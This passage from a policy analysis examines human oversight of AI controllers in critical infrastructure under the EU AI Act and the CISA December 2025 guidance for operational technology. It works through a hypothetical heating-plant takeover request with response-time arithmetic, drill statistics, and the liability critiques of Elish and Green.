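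It is less clear whether the controller that runs a plant is a safety component. The draft excludes systems that only optimise performance, and a recital in the Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. That description fits a pressure alarm better than the software running the pumps. But the July amendments count any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component, whatever its purpose. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026. Adding a human operator does not change a system's classification, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

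### The December 2025 guidance for industrial plants

The cybersecurity agencies' guidance is voluntary but more specific about machinery. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight partner agencies, covers AI in the computers and devices that control physical processes. Its advice on fail-safe design starts from the principle that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of people and equipment. It also advises that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems.

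CISA says every process that uses AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should set thresholds in advance for when to stop using the AI, for example when the quality of its output drops too far, and include ways to bypass or replace it in their safety and emergency procedures. CISA also suggests contracts that specify when AI features can be disabled and let the operator disable them. Without such a contract, a plant's operators might discover during an emergency that only the supplier can do so.

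The fallback to conventional automation is an important addition to Article 14 because a simpler controller can keep the process steady while a person investigates, as in the Simplex architecture. The AI Act also mentions backup and fail-safe plans, but only as one possible way to make a system robust.

The guidance recommends that staff maintain their manual skills so they can take over, and that they learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. It also warns that false alarms tire and distract operators, and advises owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. If a controller encounters one real emergency a year and raises one false alarm a week, about 52 of its 53 takeover requests are unnecessary.

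Both of the guidance's worked examples concern AI that predicts when equipment needs maintenance. One is meant to detect generator failures 30 days ahead, which leaves time for a person to check the prediction. The guidance describes AI in direct control as riskier, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It recommends adding points at which a person must intervene, but gives no example of a person taking over such a system within minutes.

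### A takeover request two minutes before damage

Suppose an AI controller runs the gas boilers and pumps of a plant that heats a European city. The owner is a designated critical entity and installed the controller in 2028, and the authorities have classified it as high-risk. One night, the flow and temperature readings for one boiler stop agreeing. The controller cannot tell whether a pump or a sensor has failed, finds no setting that it can predict to be safe, and sends a takeover request. If the pump has failed, the boiler will suffer damage in 120 seconds. (Real boilers usually have an independent cut-out for this, which the example leaves out at first.)

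| Question | AI Act | December 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the fallback? | The provider designs for it and the owner assigns staff | Humans are responsible for functional safety |
| What must the operator be able to do? | Understand, override and stop the controller | Check its output by other means and run the process by hand |
| What happens if nobody responds? | No general rule | Conventional automation or manual control takes over |
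| How much time must the operator have? | No figure | No figure |
| What proves that the takeover works? | No set drill or success rate | No set drill or success rate |

If an operator has 120 seconds to take over and needs 10 to notice the request, 60 to work out what has failed, 20 to decide and 20 to act, the takeover succeeds with 10 seconds to spare. If the operator is in another room and needs 30 more seconds to get back, it fails. The nuclear standard in use in the United States allows at least five minutes for diagnosis alone, even for common events, so a safety analysis under that standard could not rely on this operator.

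The stop button in clause (e) is much more promising. Suppose it shuts off the gas to the affected boiler, which becomes safe 20 seconds later. If the operator needs 10 seconds to notice the request and 10 to decide and press the button, the boiler is safe after 40 seconds. Even if the operator takes twice as long, half of the two minutes remains. The operator doesn't need to diagnose the fault, because shutting off the gas is safe whether the pump or the sensor has failed.

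But if the same action is safe in either case, the plant does not need a person to perform it. A simple device could shut off the gas automatically after, say, 80 seconds, early enough to protect the boiler. The operator would have until then to find a better solution, and if they failed, the city would be cooler for an hour or two. This is close to the guidance's fallback to conventional automation, and much the same as the cut-out that real boilers already have.

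Article 14 requires a person to be able to overrule the AI, but British nuclear inspectors do not want operators to be able to switch off a safety system that is working correctly. The owner can satisfy both by keeping the cut-out separate from the AI, so that the operator can overrule the AI at any time but cannot disable the cut-out while the boiler is too hot.

During the two minutes, the controller should also keep the other boilers running so that the operator does not have to manage the whole plant while diagnosing one boiler. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly recommends that software agents hold back only the actions that depend on a person's decision and continue with the rest.

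If an intruder has falsified the readings, the operator needs other evidence, as the guidance advises. A dial thermometer wired straight to the control room could show within seconds whether the readings are false, but one in the boiler house, a three-minute walk away, is too far to check before the deadline.

The two-minute request is hardest to justify if the process has no safe state and no simpler controller can hold it steady, because safety then depends on the operator's diagnosis. One could argue that such a plant breaches Article 14, since nobody can oversee it effectively in so little time. The owner could reply that the operator is trained, has the authority to act and succeeded in a drill. The Act sets no minimum response time that a court could use to settle the dispute.

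### The missing minimum time and proof of success

The rules could require each company to state the time available to its operators and show that they need less. A single limit for every plant would make little sense, because two minutes is plenty of time to press a button but not to drive to a pumping station. European standards bodies are working on something like this. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft standard on human oversight, has clauses on the "reaction timeframe", on situations in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and on testing for automation bias. DIN invited comments on the draft until October 2026. The draft is not specific to any sector, according to the British listing, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so each industry would probably still have to work out its own times.

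Proving that human oversight works is harder. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) weighs simple checklists, which may not show whether oversight works, against experiments with real people, which take more effort and depend on the setting. A checklist for the heating plant might confirm that the operator has a certificate, a manual and a stop button, but none of these shows that the operator can find a failed pump in 60 seconds at three in the morning.

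Even a run of successful drills is weaker evidence of reliable takeovers than it seems. If one takeover in four failed, an operator team would still have about a 6 per cent chance of passing ten drills in a row (0.75¹⁰). To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of takeovers succeed, a plant would need 59 successes in a row. The drills would also have to surprise the operators, since airline pilots performed worse in emergencies they did not expect.

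A deeper reason why lawmakers have not set a pass mark, according to *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, is that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". This is a fair point for AI that helps decide who gets a loan. It is weaker for a boiler, where engineers can calculate when damage begins and time how long people take to respond. An owner can do both without a universal standard.

### Blame for the person who could not have succeeded

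In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human fallback can end up protecting the company more than the public. She calls the operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest to the failure takes the blame, even if they had little control, which protects the technology's reputation.

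One of her cases is Three Mile Island. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error. Yet the plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the filter that started the accident, and staff had tested valves under instructions that cut corners to save time and money. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to treating their actions in isolation from the designers, managers and regulators who shaped them.

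The aftermath of the Tempe crash supports her concern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator had some control, but not over the one-second delay, the disabled Volvo brakes or the decision to remove the second operator. In the Air France case, by contrast, the two companies were convicted, but only 17 years after the crash.

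The best reply to Elish is that the law can be written to assign responsibility to whoever has control. Articles 14 and 26 place duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual operator. High-risk systems must also keep automatic records, which can show whether the takeover request came in time and what the operator could see. In the heating plant, an investigator could use these records to establish that the operator had two minutes for a task that takes most people three.

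National courts, not the AI Act, decide who pays or goes to prison after an accident. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have helped with problems of evidence in AI cases. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, cover software and make it easier to claim from a manufacturer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal analysis by Fink, which finds that Article 14 risks making the overseer a "liability sponge" for failures that nobody in that position could prevent. Britain protects people in self-driving cars more directly by giving them immunity, but the Act gives plant operators no equivalent.

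### Oversight as an excuse for a poor system

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found little evidence that people can correct algorithms' mistakes as the policies expect. He argues that the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security, which lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes.

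Green writes about government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, but the argument also applies to machinery. The heating plant's owner might admit that the AI controller sometimes fails and point to the operator as the safeguard. If the operator cannot act within two minutes, the plant is not protected, and the owner may have spent less on a cut-out because an operator was there. Fink describes a similar trade-off, in which more human oversight goes with weaker safeguards elsewhere.

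*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a partial answer. It treats oversight as one layer of a wider risk-management system, effective only if it reduces harm, including any harm people cause by intervening, and it requires somebody to evaluate whether it does. Article 14 fits this view fairly well because it directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied.

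Combining an operator with an automatic cut-out also makes damage less likely. Suppose an operator working alone fails to prevent damage in one emergency in four, and a cut-out fails in one in 1,000. If the operator backs up the cut-out and the two fail independently, damage occurs in one emergency in 4,000. Most of that benefit disappears if both rely on the same faulty temperature reading.

Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should review both before adoption. Such evidence is easier to get for physical plants than for courts, because a simulator can show within minutes whether an operator prevented a boiler failure, while nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The AI Act does not go this far for infrastructure. Providers of these systems generally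 assess their own compliance, with no outside check before the sale, so the company that profits from the controller is also the first to judge whether a person can take over from it.
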